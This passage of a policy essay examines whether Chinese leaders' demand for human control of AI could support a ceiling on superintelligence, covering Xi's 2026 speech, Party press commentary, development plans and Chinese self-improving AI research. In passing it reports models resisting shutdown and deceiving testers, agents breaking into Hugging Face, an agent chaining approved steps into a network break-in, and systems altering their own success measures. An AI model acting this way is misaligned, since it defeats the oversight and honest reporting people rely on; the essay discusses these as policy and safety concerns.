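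The company's stronger model would fall into the fourth level, so it would need a licence before release. The essay also proposes splitting up the loop so that no single system can suggest a change, judge the result and approve its own deployment. Outside bodies would get real access to the model, and developers would keep records that nobody could alter.

Companies would have an incentive to understate the AI's share of the work, and they could dispute whether it did "most of the research" or only a large part. Inspectors with access to the records would have a reasonable chance of settling such disputes. The scheme would also regulate self-improvement before a model becomes superintelligent, which no Chinese regulation yet does.

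## What Xi Jinping and the Party press mean by human control

In his Shanghai speech, Xi Jinping paired the principle that AI must always remain under human control with four safeguards: laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The leadership uses "human control" to mean that people keep the final say over AI and that AI remains their tool. The principle does not limit how capable AI may become.

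An official can demand human control of AI without wanting a ceiling on its capability, unless the official also believes that people could never control a superintelligence. A trading program that keeps selling shares after its owner tells it to stop violates the principle of human control, even though it isn't superintelligent. A model that outperforms every human expert would satisfy the principle if it stopped on command and reported its plans accurately. A capability ceiling would permit the trading program and forbid the model.

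### The speech of 17 July 2026

Xi began with four questions, the first being how people should get along with machines that have begun to think. He then made four points, on growth, safety, respect for different cultures and global governance, in that order.

On safety, he said AI should be a "trusted tool" (可信工具). He asked governments to take seriously both "inherent" risks (内生), which come from the technology itself, and "secondary" risks (衍生), which come from its use. A model that deceives its testers would presumably be an inherent risk. He then named the four safeguards.

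Of the four, only laws could limit how capable models become, for example by forbidding companies to train models above a certain level. Officials use monitoring to see what a model is doing, early warning to learn that trouble is near, and emergency response to deal with it once it has arrived. A government could build all three systems and still let companies make their models as capable as they liked.

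The warning about loss of control comes near the end, in a sentence that is more precise in Chinese than in the official English. The English version begins "With AI advancing at a staggering speed". In the Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve (越……越……, "the more … the more") their measures against loss of control (防范失控). He took the pace of AI as given and called for governance to keep up with it. A call for a slowdown would have let AI advance only as fast as safeguards improved.

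Much of the rest of the speech promoted development. Xi called AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and wanted it to upgrade traditional industries and help create new ones. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised AI application centres for six regional groupings, including the African Union and BRICS. He compared AI to a fine horse (千里马) that should run fast and steadily.

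Immediately after demanding human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security over that of others. Ng and Chan (2026) call this a longstanding Chinese complaint in the Associated Press report *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, and describe how American restrictions have kept advanced technology from China. Beijing would probably likewise object to any limit on AI that seemed designed to preserve an American lead.

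ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written the day after the speech, argues that Xi has raised technical AI safety to "the highest policy agenda", which fairly describes the topic's new rank. Wen Ping quotes Xi's earlier remark to a gathering of China's leading scientists, on 8 July, that the "double-edged sword" effect of technologies such as AI was increasingly evident. But officials can respond to a high-ranking concern in many ways, and they can order more testing much more easily than a limit on capability. ChinaTalk also cites a Reuters report that regulators were considering restrictions on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a rule would limit who can use a model without limiting how capable it becomes.

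### The official line since 2023

Chinese officials had been making similar demands for three years, and MIRI's memo quotes the main ones. In July 2023 Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that the world must prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He asked for the ability to press a stop button, testing throughout an AI system's life cycle, and a guarantee that machines would not kill autonomously. Zhang and Xi both compared AI to a horse that people must be able to steer and stop, but neither suggested making AI less powerful.

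China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in October 2023, supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. It also encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks. A government that follows this advice has a reason to want better AI, since it expects AI to help detect fakes, block attacks and test other models.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to arguing for restraint at Davos in January 2025. He warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. If competition is the cause, a binding limit on all the competitors would be a natural remedy. Ding called for "robust rules" under the United Nations but, in the passage MIRI quotes, did not specify what they should restrict.

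In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", and the Global AI Governance Action Plan called for a widely recognised safety framework. Xi repeated Li's call almost word for word a year later, which suggests governments had made little progress on it.

Xi applied the principle of human control most clearly in November 2024, when he met President Joe Biden and both agreed that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. Here the principle is fairly definite, because a person must make the decision to launch. But the agreement restricts only this use of AI. Either country could still give its commanders an AI adviser of any ability, provided the commanders made the decision themselves, though they might find such an adviser hard to overrule.

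### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Shortly before the 2026 Shanghai conference, China and 29 other countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, agreed to found it. According to Ng and Chan, state media described it as a Shanghai-based intergovernmental organisation that promotes global AI governance.

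Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South, whose developing countries fear being left behind in AI. He said it would unite countries to promote both development and governance, but did not mention any power to restrict what its members build. The state media description that Ng and Chan report does not mention one either. If the founding agreement limited AI capabilities, Xi would have had good reason to announce it in a speech that warned about loss of control.

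WAICO would also be an awkward place to negotiate a ceiling with the United States. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group described it to Ng and Chan as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains with countries such as Japan, Britain and India. A ceiling needs the agreement of the countries whose companies are closest to superintelligence, and Washington is unlikely to accept one from an organisation it sees as a rival. WAICO could be more useful later, by persuading its members to adopt a ceiling that China and the United States had already negotiated.

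### AI as a tool in the Party press

*Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿), a theory journal from the publisher of *Qiushi*, invited three experts to write about AI in June 2026. One of them, Yang Jianlei (2026), argues in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?") that people really want AI to extend human abilities and carry out the will of society, not to be a separate "mind". Yang Jianlei considers panic about machines replacing people a misunderstanding that could endanger China by leading to strategic misjudgement.

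Yang Jianlei also writes that AI is still in essence "materialised labour and an extension of human intellect", however ingenious the algorithms and however large the computing clusters. Wen Ping used almost the same Chinese sentence in *Qiushi* a month later, which suggests that Party writers were drawing on a common formula.

The formula is reasonable as a demand, since people have good reasons to want AI to remain a tool, but it is much less convincing as a prediction. Yang Jianlei supports it by pointing out that AI has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. But the models in TC260's examples resisted shutdown and deceived testers without needing any of these. A writer who assumes AI is a tool by nature will tend to treat such behaviour as a defect to repair and see little reason to stop making models more capable.

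Wen Ping's idea of control is also more political than the ability to switch AI off. The essay describes a "deeper danger" in which AI decides how to distribute information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question it. The proposed ethics reviews would begin at the research stage, so they could cover work still in the laboratory. But the purpose would be to protect people's rights and their status as masters of technology, and Wen Ping does not ask reviewers to reject a model for being too capable. Wen Ping writes that criticising faith in algorithms "is by no means" turning against technology.

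On 24 July 2026 the *Qiushi* website published a more alarmed commentary, prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) compares OpenAI's agents to exam candidates who break out of the exam room and search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control. Zhong also includes an objection from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people see the risk as real.

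Zhong observes that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a sequence its designers never imagined. This is a problem for the official idea of control. Suppose an agent asks permission to read a file, then to contact a server, then to install a program, and a supervisor approves each request because it looks harmless. Through these steps, the agent breaks into another company's network, even though the supervisor had the final say on each one.

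To prevent this, Zhong wants agents to have clear limits on their authority and developers to keep traceable records of what the agents do. Zhong also wants leading companies to be prudent in research and add guardrails to their models, but says the right response to the danger is "never" to refuse to develop or use AI. Zhong criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation, and the United States for paying too little attention to safety. Zhong doesn't propose a ceiling on AI, although one wouldn't strictly contradict this position, because companies could still develop and use AI below it.

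### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

The Party press gave its most serious warning on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. It appeared in a *Qiushi* article by Qing Yuan (青原), 如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战 ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The journal's website lists no post for Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name like Wen Ping. By the usual ranking of Party publications, the article would therefore carry less authority than an editorial and much less than a speech by Xi.

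On 27 November the website published a shorter piece, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which directs readers to Qing Yuan's article for more. It contains the warning in Chinese, saying that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (已有脱离人类约束的迹象). It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks that threaten human survival may even emerge.

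jacquesthibs points out that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". In the strict sense, an intelligence explosion is what self-improvement might cause if each AI quickly built a much better one. In the loose sense, the phrase could simply describe the current rush of new models. The rest of the website's piece makes the strict reading somewhat more likely. It describes AI as able to iterate autonomously and advanced agents as already showing "continuous self-evolution", with limits that traditional assessments cannot easily predict.

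If officials cannot predict what a model will be able to do, they have a reason to set a ceiling that stops development before it reaches a dangerous level, but they would also struggle to decide where that ceiling should be. The website's piece draws neither conclusion and describes governance as aiming at a moving target.

The warning about human survival is one sentence at the end of a list of cross-border risks, after fake recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The writers introduce it with "more alarming still," so they evidently considered it the worst of these dangers. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2025 study of TC260's second framework, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

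Sheehan is judging the article's language, and an article can describe a danger in strong terms while proposing a mild remedy. jacquesthibs reports that the article does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. The website's piece supports the more cautious reading, arguing that no country can manage these risks alone and that the world must govern AI together. It also objects to the concentration of AI in a few developed countries, which by the World Bank's count have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Distributing AI more fairly would mean more development in more places, which is hard to combine with a general slowdown but could be compatible with a high limit on how advanced AI may become.

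The text is still important because it brings the official demand for control closer to an argument for a ceiling. That argument needs two premises:

1. AI must always remain under human control.
2. Nobody can currently keep a superintelligence under human control.
3. Therefore, nobody should build a superintelligence until someone can.

Xi has endorsed the first premise. Zeng Yi argues for the second in an interview published by *People's Daily*. In the same interview, the newspaper's commentator, Peng Fei, describes the race that makes the problem urgent, saying that some developed countries have pressed the accelerator "to the floor" in developing superintelligence (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Zeng replies that a country might create the first superintelligence alone, but could not make it safe for everyone without international cooperation.

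*Qiushi* warns only that AI may develop unexpected goals, which does not amount to the second premise. An official could fully accept that warning and conclude that China needs better monitoring. To justify a ceiling, the leadership would also have to believe that monitoring will fail, and nothing in Xi's speech suggests that he does.

### Chen Yixin's essay

On 13 September 2026, two months before the *Qiushi* article, Chen Yixin published an essay with very different priorities in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Chen is the minister of state security and runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, a French commentary on the essay, Halter (2026) observes that Chen borrowed phrases from Xi's Shanghai speech and invoked Xi's thought on building China into a cyber power.

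Chen listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times gives the first two. The top risk is damage to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to manipulate how a population thinks. Cyberthreats come second, because AI could make it much easier to collect sensitive and personal information. Thorbecke found no mention of human extinction in the essay.

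The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026) calls the danger Chen saw to the Party's hold on power "immediate". Halter also thinks the Party worries most about losing control of the political process. These are reasonable interpretations of Chen's essay, but a security minister's job is to look for threats to the state, and a science minister might have listed a different risk first.

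Chen's essay should carry more weight than Qing Yuan's as evidence of what the government will do, because he is a serving minister writing about his own field. But the two don't necessarily represent opposing camps. TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI the day after Chen's essay, and the regulator that runs his magazine also guides the committee's work. Chinese officials evidently worry about both kinds of danger, though they have far more experience with the kind Chen put first.

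### Whether fear for Party rule favours a ceiling

The first two risks on Chen's list are weak reasons to limit superintelligence. People can already use AI to make convincing deepfakes and run influence campaigns, so a limit would come too late to prevent them. The Party has more direct remedies, such as filtering content, registering users and punishing those who spread fakes. These would tighten control over the public while leaving laboratories free to build more capable models, which could even help the censors.

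The leadership might still cap AI capabilities out of fear for Party rule if it came to see very advanced AI as a rival source of power. The first two threats in the table come from Chen's list, and the others are possible extensions of his concern.

| Threat to Party rule | Likely first response | Would a ceiling help? |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and influence campaigns | Control content and users | Hardly, because existing models are good enough |
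| Theft of sensitive data | Strengthen cybersecurity | Partly, because more capable models may be better attackers |
| A Chinese company whose AI gives it power to rival the state's | Supervise the company or take over the system | Yes, but the Party might prefer to own the AI |
| A foreign government with superintelligence | Build one first or negotiate a limit | Yes, if both sides can check compliance |
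| A superintelligence that nobody can control | Prevent anyone from building it | Yes |

The company in the third row would be dangerous to the Party because someone else controlled its AI. Transferring that control to the state would solve the problem for the leadership, and would be easier than giving up the technology. A foreign superintelligence gives the Party a reason both to race and to negotiate. The choice would depend on whether Chinese leaders expected to win and whether they trusted the other side to keep an agreement.

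Only the last threat clearly favours a ceiling over ownership or a race. If nobody can control a superintelligence, neither can the Party, and winning the race would not protect its rule. An authoritarian government might find this argument especially persuasive, because it would lose the monopoly on power that it most wants to keep. But its leaders might also be slow to accept it, because they are used to making companies and citizens obey and may assume they can do the same with a machine.

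Some evidence suggests how they might be persuaded. Zhong Yan described the break-in by OpenAI's agents as a failure of American regulation, and the incident supported the claim that China takes safety more seriously. A similar break-in by a Chinese model would be harder to explain that way, particularly if the model had deceived the officials who tested it. Chen's ministry could then treat the model itself, and not only the people who might misuse it, as a threat to state security.

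## Development goals that pull against limits

Chinese leaders who warn about losing control of AI are also counting on it for economic growth, better services and a stronger position against the United States. A limit that stopped everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, would block one of these goals only if China needed such AI to reach it.

### Adoption targets

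In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The level of AI that China needs to meet that goal depends on what other countries build. If an American company created superintelligence, China could hardly claim to lead without it. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found only one passing reference to AGI in the plan, about research on mathematical models and theories of AGI.

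The main policy since then is "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. In its August 2025 opinions on the programme, the State Council (2025) wanted adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wanted China to have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society by 2035, but set no figure for this.

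The Chinese text doesn't specify whether the percentages are shares of people, households or companies. It uses the term 应用普及率, roughly "rate of widespread use". Geopolitechs' *China Releases AI Plus Policy* interprets the term as a share of people, and compares the expected growth with the spread of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018. The State Council's examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables, so a family might count towards the target after buying a new phone, even if nobody in it used an agent. On any of these readings, the target measures how widely people use AI, and companies could meet it with models well below superintelligence.

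Local governments have copied the target. In July 2026, Chongqing adopted the same 90% goal for 2030 and added its own goal of building core "smart economy" industries worth more than 250 billion yuan. Officials could meet both goals without any advance in the best models, by persuading hospitals, factories and shops to use existing ones.

The science goals are harder to classify. The State Council wants AI to speed up major original discoveries, which it calls "from zero to one". Specialised models can help with many of these, but a superintelligence might help far more, and the State Council did not specify how many discoveries would be enough. It also wants AI to drive technological research and development generally. That goal does not obviously exclude research on AI itself, which is where self-improvement would begin.

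The opinions say little about the dangers of very capable AI. The security section names opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, and calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. It does not mention loss of control, although TC260 made preventing it a principle of its framework three weeks later.

### The Five-Year Plan

AI is much more prominent in China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) than in the previous one. In DigiChina's March 2026 forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, put the number of times the plan mentions AI at 52, up from six.

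Among the plan's 20 main indicators, the closest to an AI target is the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which should rise from about 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. These industries also include telecommunications, cloud computing and chips, so the share could rise without better AI. The planners classed this target as "expected" (预期性), whereas they classed cuts in carbon emissions per unit of GDP as "binding" (约束性). China Daily's video explainer *15th Five-Year Plan* puts the expected size of AI-related industries at more than 10 trillion yuan ($1.47 trillion), which companies could reach by selling many robots, phones and business agents.

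The planners want service industries to use agents in finance, logistics and software, AI tutors in education, and diagnostic assistants in local clinics. They also want robots to take jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. A village clinic would benefit more from a cheap assistant that rarely makes mistakes than from a model that could reason better than any specialist in Beijing.

After encouraging work on agents, robots and groups of cooperating AI systems, the planners call for exploring ways to develop 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer in the DigiChina forum, called this the closest the plan gets to AGI. She also pointed out that the term does not appear in the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year. She concluded that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing but not urgent.

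Costigan's reading is reasonable, but she overlooked a second reference. In a box on brain science, the planners call for building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (类脑通用智能系统), and "build" is a stronger verb than "explore". But the phrase comes at the end of a list that also covers treatments for brain diseases, so it looks more like one research project among many than the centre of a national effort.

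The planners also want to assess and build (论证建设) ultra-large computing clusters. These could train frontier models, but they could also run ordinary models for hundreds of millions of users. The governance chapter covers algorithm filing, safety assessments and risk management over the whole life of an AI system, but sets no upper limit on how capable a system may be.

| Goal | What it measures | Does it need superintelligence? |
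|---|---|---|
| World's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (2017 plan) | China's rank | Cannot be told; depends on what rivals build |
| Adoption above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 (AI Plus) | Spread of smart devices and agents | No, only wide use |
| Faster scientific breakthroughs (AI Plus) | No figure | Cannot be told |
| Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 (Five-Year Plan) | Value added, including telecoms and chips | No, only wide use |
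| AI in clinics, schools, finance and logistics (both) | No separate figure | No, only wide use |
| Exploring paths to AGI (Five-Year Plan) | No figure or date | No, but the research could lead there |

A limit on superintelligence would not affect the goals that have numbers and dates in the two recent documents. A pause of all frontier AI would hinder them, because better general models would make many of these services cheaper and more reliable. A ban on unsupervised self-improvement might also slow the AGI research before anyone came near superintelligence.

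### Self-reliance in chips and models

Beijing also wants to make its own chips, software and models, so that no foreign government can cut off the supply. This goal does not require superintelligence either, since China could make all its own chips and run only modest models on them.

In its 15th Five-Year Plan, the Chinese government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies (quoted from an English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*). It also calls for a "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控) system of hardware and software for AI. Writing for DigiChina, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society attributes the tone, which is sharper than in the previous plan, to American semiconductor restrictions that began in 2022, after China had drafted that plan.

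In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) compared China's chip effort to the Manhattan Project. He cited estimates by the research firm IDC that Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, the American company Nvidia had at least 90% of the market. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. The main obstacle is manufacturing, because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese factories have to use older machines in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

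The government backs its calls for domestic chips with financial incentives. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% price advantage when public bodies compare bids. Subsidies reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because compatibility had in practice become a requirement for large public contracts.

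The pursuit of self-reliance gives Chinese officials a reason to see any outside limit on AI as containment. According to Chan, American officials feared that China would gain a decisive advantage if it reached AGI first, and this fear became a key rationale for the chip controls. Chinese officials have so far seen Washington cite very advanced AI as a reason to deny them technology. If a foreign government proposed a cap on the computing power used to train models, Chinese officials would probably suspect the same purpose, even if the cap also applied to American companies. They could see it as making permanent the shortage of computing power that they are spending heavily to end.

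This suspicion is about who sets and enforces a limit, so it would apply to a modest limit as much as a strict one. It would be weaker if China had helped write the rules. Domestic chips also make it harder for Washington to restrain Chinese AI without Beijing's agreement, because an export ban has less effect on a company that buys from Huawei.

### Whether Beijing seeks AGI

Writers who disagree about China's "race to AGI" often mean different things by it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian recommends first asking what someone means by AGI and whom they mean by China. A state can fund AGI research without trying to reach AGI first, and it can do either without wanting superintelligence.

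Chan argues that Beijing is not racing. He notes that AI Plus doesn't directly mention AGI, and that Xi didn't mention it when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, studied AI in April 2025. The readout of a 2023 Politburo meeting did use 通用人工智能, which can be translated as AGI. Chan takes it to mean "general AI", because a later *People's Daily* article contrasted it with specialised AI that can do only particular tasks.

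That article is weaker support than Chan suggests, because it also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it draws inferences as a human does, which is close to the usual English meaning of AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) begin their discussion of misconceptions in CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* with the Chinese term. The wording of official documents is unlikely to settle the dispute.

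Chan's explanation of why Beijing would not race is more persuasive. Chinese policymakers are unsure that today's methods lead to AGI. They also seem to doubt that the first country to build it would win permanently, since Chinese companies have often caught up quickly once others proved a technology worked. And they treat AI much as they treated the internet, as something to spread through the whole economy. AI Plus closely resembles the 2015 programme "Internet Plus". The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise argues that Beijing puts long-term development first.

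Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". For contrast, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report whose headline described China as "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Their paper is mainly about the dangers of racing and relies on other commentators for its account of China, so it adds little independent evidence to Chan's.

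The fullest case that Beijing is interested in AGI comes from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that the Party wants both wide use of AI, which brings in money and political support, and frontier breakthroughs, which give China control over the technology. If this is right, Chan cannot treat the focus on applications as evidence against an interest in AGI.

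Johnson's best evidence comes from government and research institutions. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which is hard to read as ordinary chatbot development. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths" to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems, and in 2024 a software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI centre. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) also find that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring alternatives to large language models as paths to AGI.

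Other parts of Johnson's case rely more on interpretation. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that scientists should venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. Johnson believes the speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI, though he acknowledges that Xi did not use the term. He also describes the AI Plus targets as "AGI-linked", but they measure the use of devices and agents. The "general AI" competitions he cites in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for applications, and local officials may have used the name because it was fashionable. He treats a remark about superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign that the Party-state considers general intelligence attainable and necessary, which gives too much official weight to a company's ambitions.

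Both sides also cite the state's computing projects. Johnson includes state-built data centres in the effort to reach AGI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, explains the national computing network in the Five-Year Plan as a way to reduce waste. Local governments built too many small data centres in the wrong places, and the network would send work to idle machines. About 28% of Chinese organisations use cloud services, compared with 60% in the United States, and each one that runs its own servers competes for the same scarce chips. A country racing to build AGI would also want to avoid waste, but nothing in the plan indicates that the saved capacity would go to a single AGI project.

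On this evidence, the state supports AGI research as one of many scientific bets. There is much less evidence that it is racing to build AGI, and neither AI Plus nor the Five-Year Plan sets superintelligence as a goal. Company leaders are more ambitious, and ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes some of their projects.

### What would separate the two accounts

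Chan proposes three signs of a state-led race. Beijing would hurry to import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, take over computing power from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and stop them from publishing their best models. In February 2026, he saw none of these signs.

The second sign would be the most convincing, because a government has few reasons to put most of the country's best chips under one command other than to train a very large model. The first is weaker, because a government that is racing might still restrict chip imports if it expected Washington to cut off the supply or suspected that the chips contained a backdoor. The third could also mislead, because a company might publish one model and keep a stronger one for its own research.

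Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. If Beijing believed that AGI would decide the balance of power, it would probably close more of that gap. Instead, it has made robotics a key target of a new $138 billion venture capital fund. This fits Chan's account well but isn't conclusive, because some state institutes see robots that learn from the physical world as a path to AGI.

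A target date for human-level AI in a central document would be strong evidence for Johnson's view, as would secret funding for one laboratory or orders to researchers to stop publishing. Chan's case would be stronger if Beijing kept sending chips to factories and public services while the leading laboratories were short of them.

The events of 2026 have not settled the question. The most important new evidence for Johnson's view is the state's support for DeepSeek, whose founder has said the company's goal is AGI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation that assumes long-term state support. Funding a laboratory with that goal goes beyond promoting chatbots. But DeepSeek still intends to publish its models' weights, and Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to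 do human work". The state may also have invested for self-reliance, to keep a national champion in business.

In July, regulators were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, which would be a step towards Chan's third sign. But official priorities still looked much as he had described them. In August, an article in the trade paper China Electronics News (2026) put applications at the core of AI Plus. It argued that global competition had moved from technical performance to whole industrial ecosystems, and admitted that China was short of computing power.

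One part of Chan's argument is already out of date. He wrote in February that Chinese policy documents did not discuss AI reaching "some explosive takeoff point" in the near future. In September TC260 described a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and in November *Qiushi* warned about an "intelligence explosion". The idea has now reached official writing, but both texts presented rapid self-improvement as a danger, not a goal, so they do not show that Beijing has joined a race. Leaders who expect an intelligence explosion have more reason to prevent one, but also more reason to fear that the United States will get there first. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way takes hold.

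## Self-improving AI in Chinese companies and laboratories

The Chinese government has set no date for AGI, but several Chinese companies want to build it, and some hope to do so by having AI improve AI. Zhipu has been the most open about this, telling investors in September 2026 that its next model would train in environments built by the current one. No Chinese developer has announced a system that designs, trains and releases its own successor without people. In existing projects, which automate only part of this process, people decide what counts as an improvement and AI searches for one.

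### One loop, step by step

Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, describe one such loop in detail. They work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, and have published their code. In their main experiment, the system looked for better forms of "linear attention", a cheap way for a language model to relate each word to earlier ones. The design to beat was DeltaNet, which human researchers had invented. Each round went as follows:

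1. Propose: the system picks one of its ten best designs so far and looks up related notes and past results. A language model then writes a new design as a program, with a short explanation of the idea.
2. Run: one program rejects designs that break fixed rules, and another repairs crashes. The system then trains a small model, with about 20 million parameters, on the new design.
3. Measure: the small model takes ten standard tests. Its score combines the results with another language model's opinion of how simple, efficient and original the design is.
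4. Keep: an analysis program summarises what went right or wrong. The design, score and summary go into a database that later rounds draw on.

The system produced 1,350 designs over 1,773 rounds. The researchers tried promising ones in models of about 340 million parameters, and 105 beat DeltaNet. They then tested five of these at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01 across 16 tests, against 51.04 for DeltaNet, and the weakest beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. The best design's gain of 0.97 points is small but nearly three times that of Mamba2, a recent human design. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the new designs may run more slowly than the best human ones once engineers have optimised both.

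The system also worked on training data and methods. A model trained on text cleaned using the system's rules averaged 44.13 on 18 tests, compared with 40.17 for a model trained on the uncleaned text, although it did slightly worse on several of them. In 300 rounds on reinforcement learning, the system found ten methods that beat a standard one on a small model, and three of these also beat it on a larger model. The best raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 20% to about 32%.

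Xu and colleagues describe the result as a closed loop for AI self-improvement, but people chose the goals, the designs to beat and the tests. People also supplied about 150 notes from 100 research papers, and nearly half of the 105 successful designs came from those notes. Fewer than 7% were new ideas. More importantly, none of the four steps improves the language model that writes the proposals. Later rounds benefit from better records, but the discoveries go into other, much smaller models. To design its own successor, a system would have to produce a model that could take over the research and do it better.

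The tests must also be ones the AI cannot manipulate. Ma Xingjun, a Fudan researcher who studies safe self-improvement, has seen AI systems report that they had finished a task when they had instead changed the measure of success. He describes this in Zhang Jing's *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026) ("When AI starts upgrading itself, how can humans keep hold of the wheel?"). A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse elsewhere. Systems that reward themselves also learn to exploit their own judges. ASI-Evolve uses an AI judge during its search, but the final comparison with DeltaNet relied on standard tests.

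### The five-level roadmap

On 10 September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a roadmap for AI that takes charge of its own improvement. Some of them work at ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the researchers examine whether self-improvement could help with the rising cost of advanced models and the growing amount of computing they need.

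The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the five levels. At each one, AI takes over a decision that people make at the level below.

| Level | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades | Find the weaknesses and design the upgrades |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them | Decide what the model learns from |
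| 3 | Decides what to learn next | Decide how the model changes after release |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after release | Design the improvement process |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | Can set goals, protect the tests, grant computing power and veto releases |

The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. About three-quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% were at Level 5. 虎嗅's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese business site, places most current work at Levels 2 and 3. It names two remaining obstacles: models forget old skills as they learn new ones, and good judgement about what to research is hard to automate.

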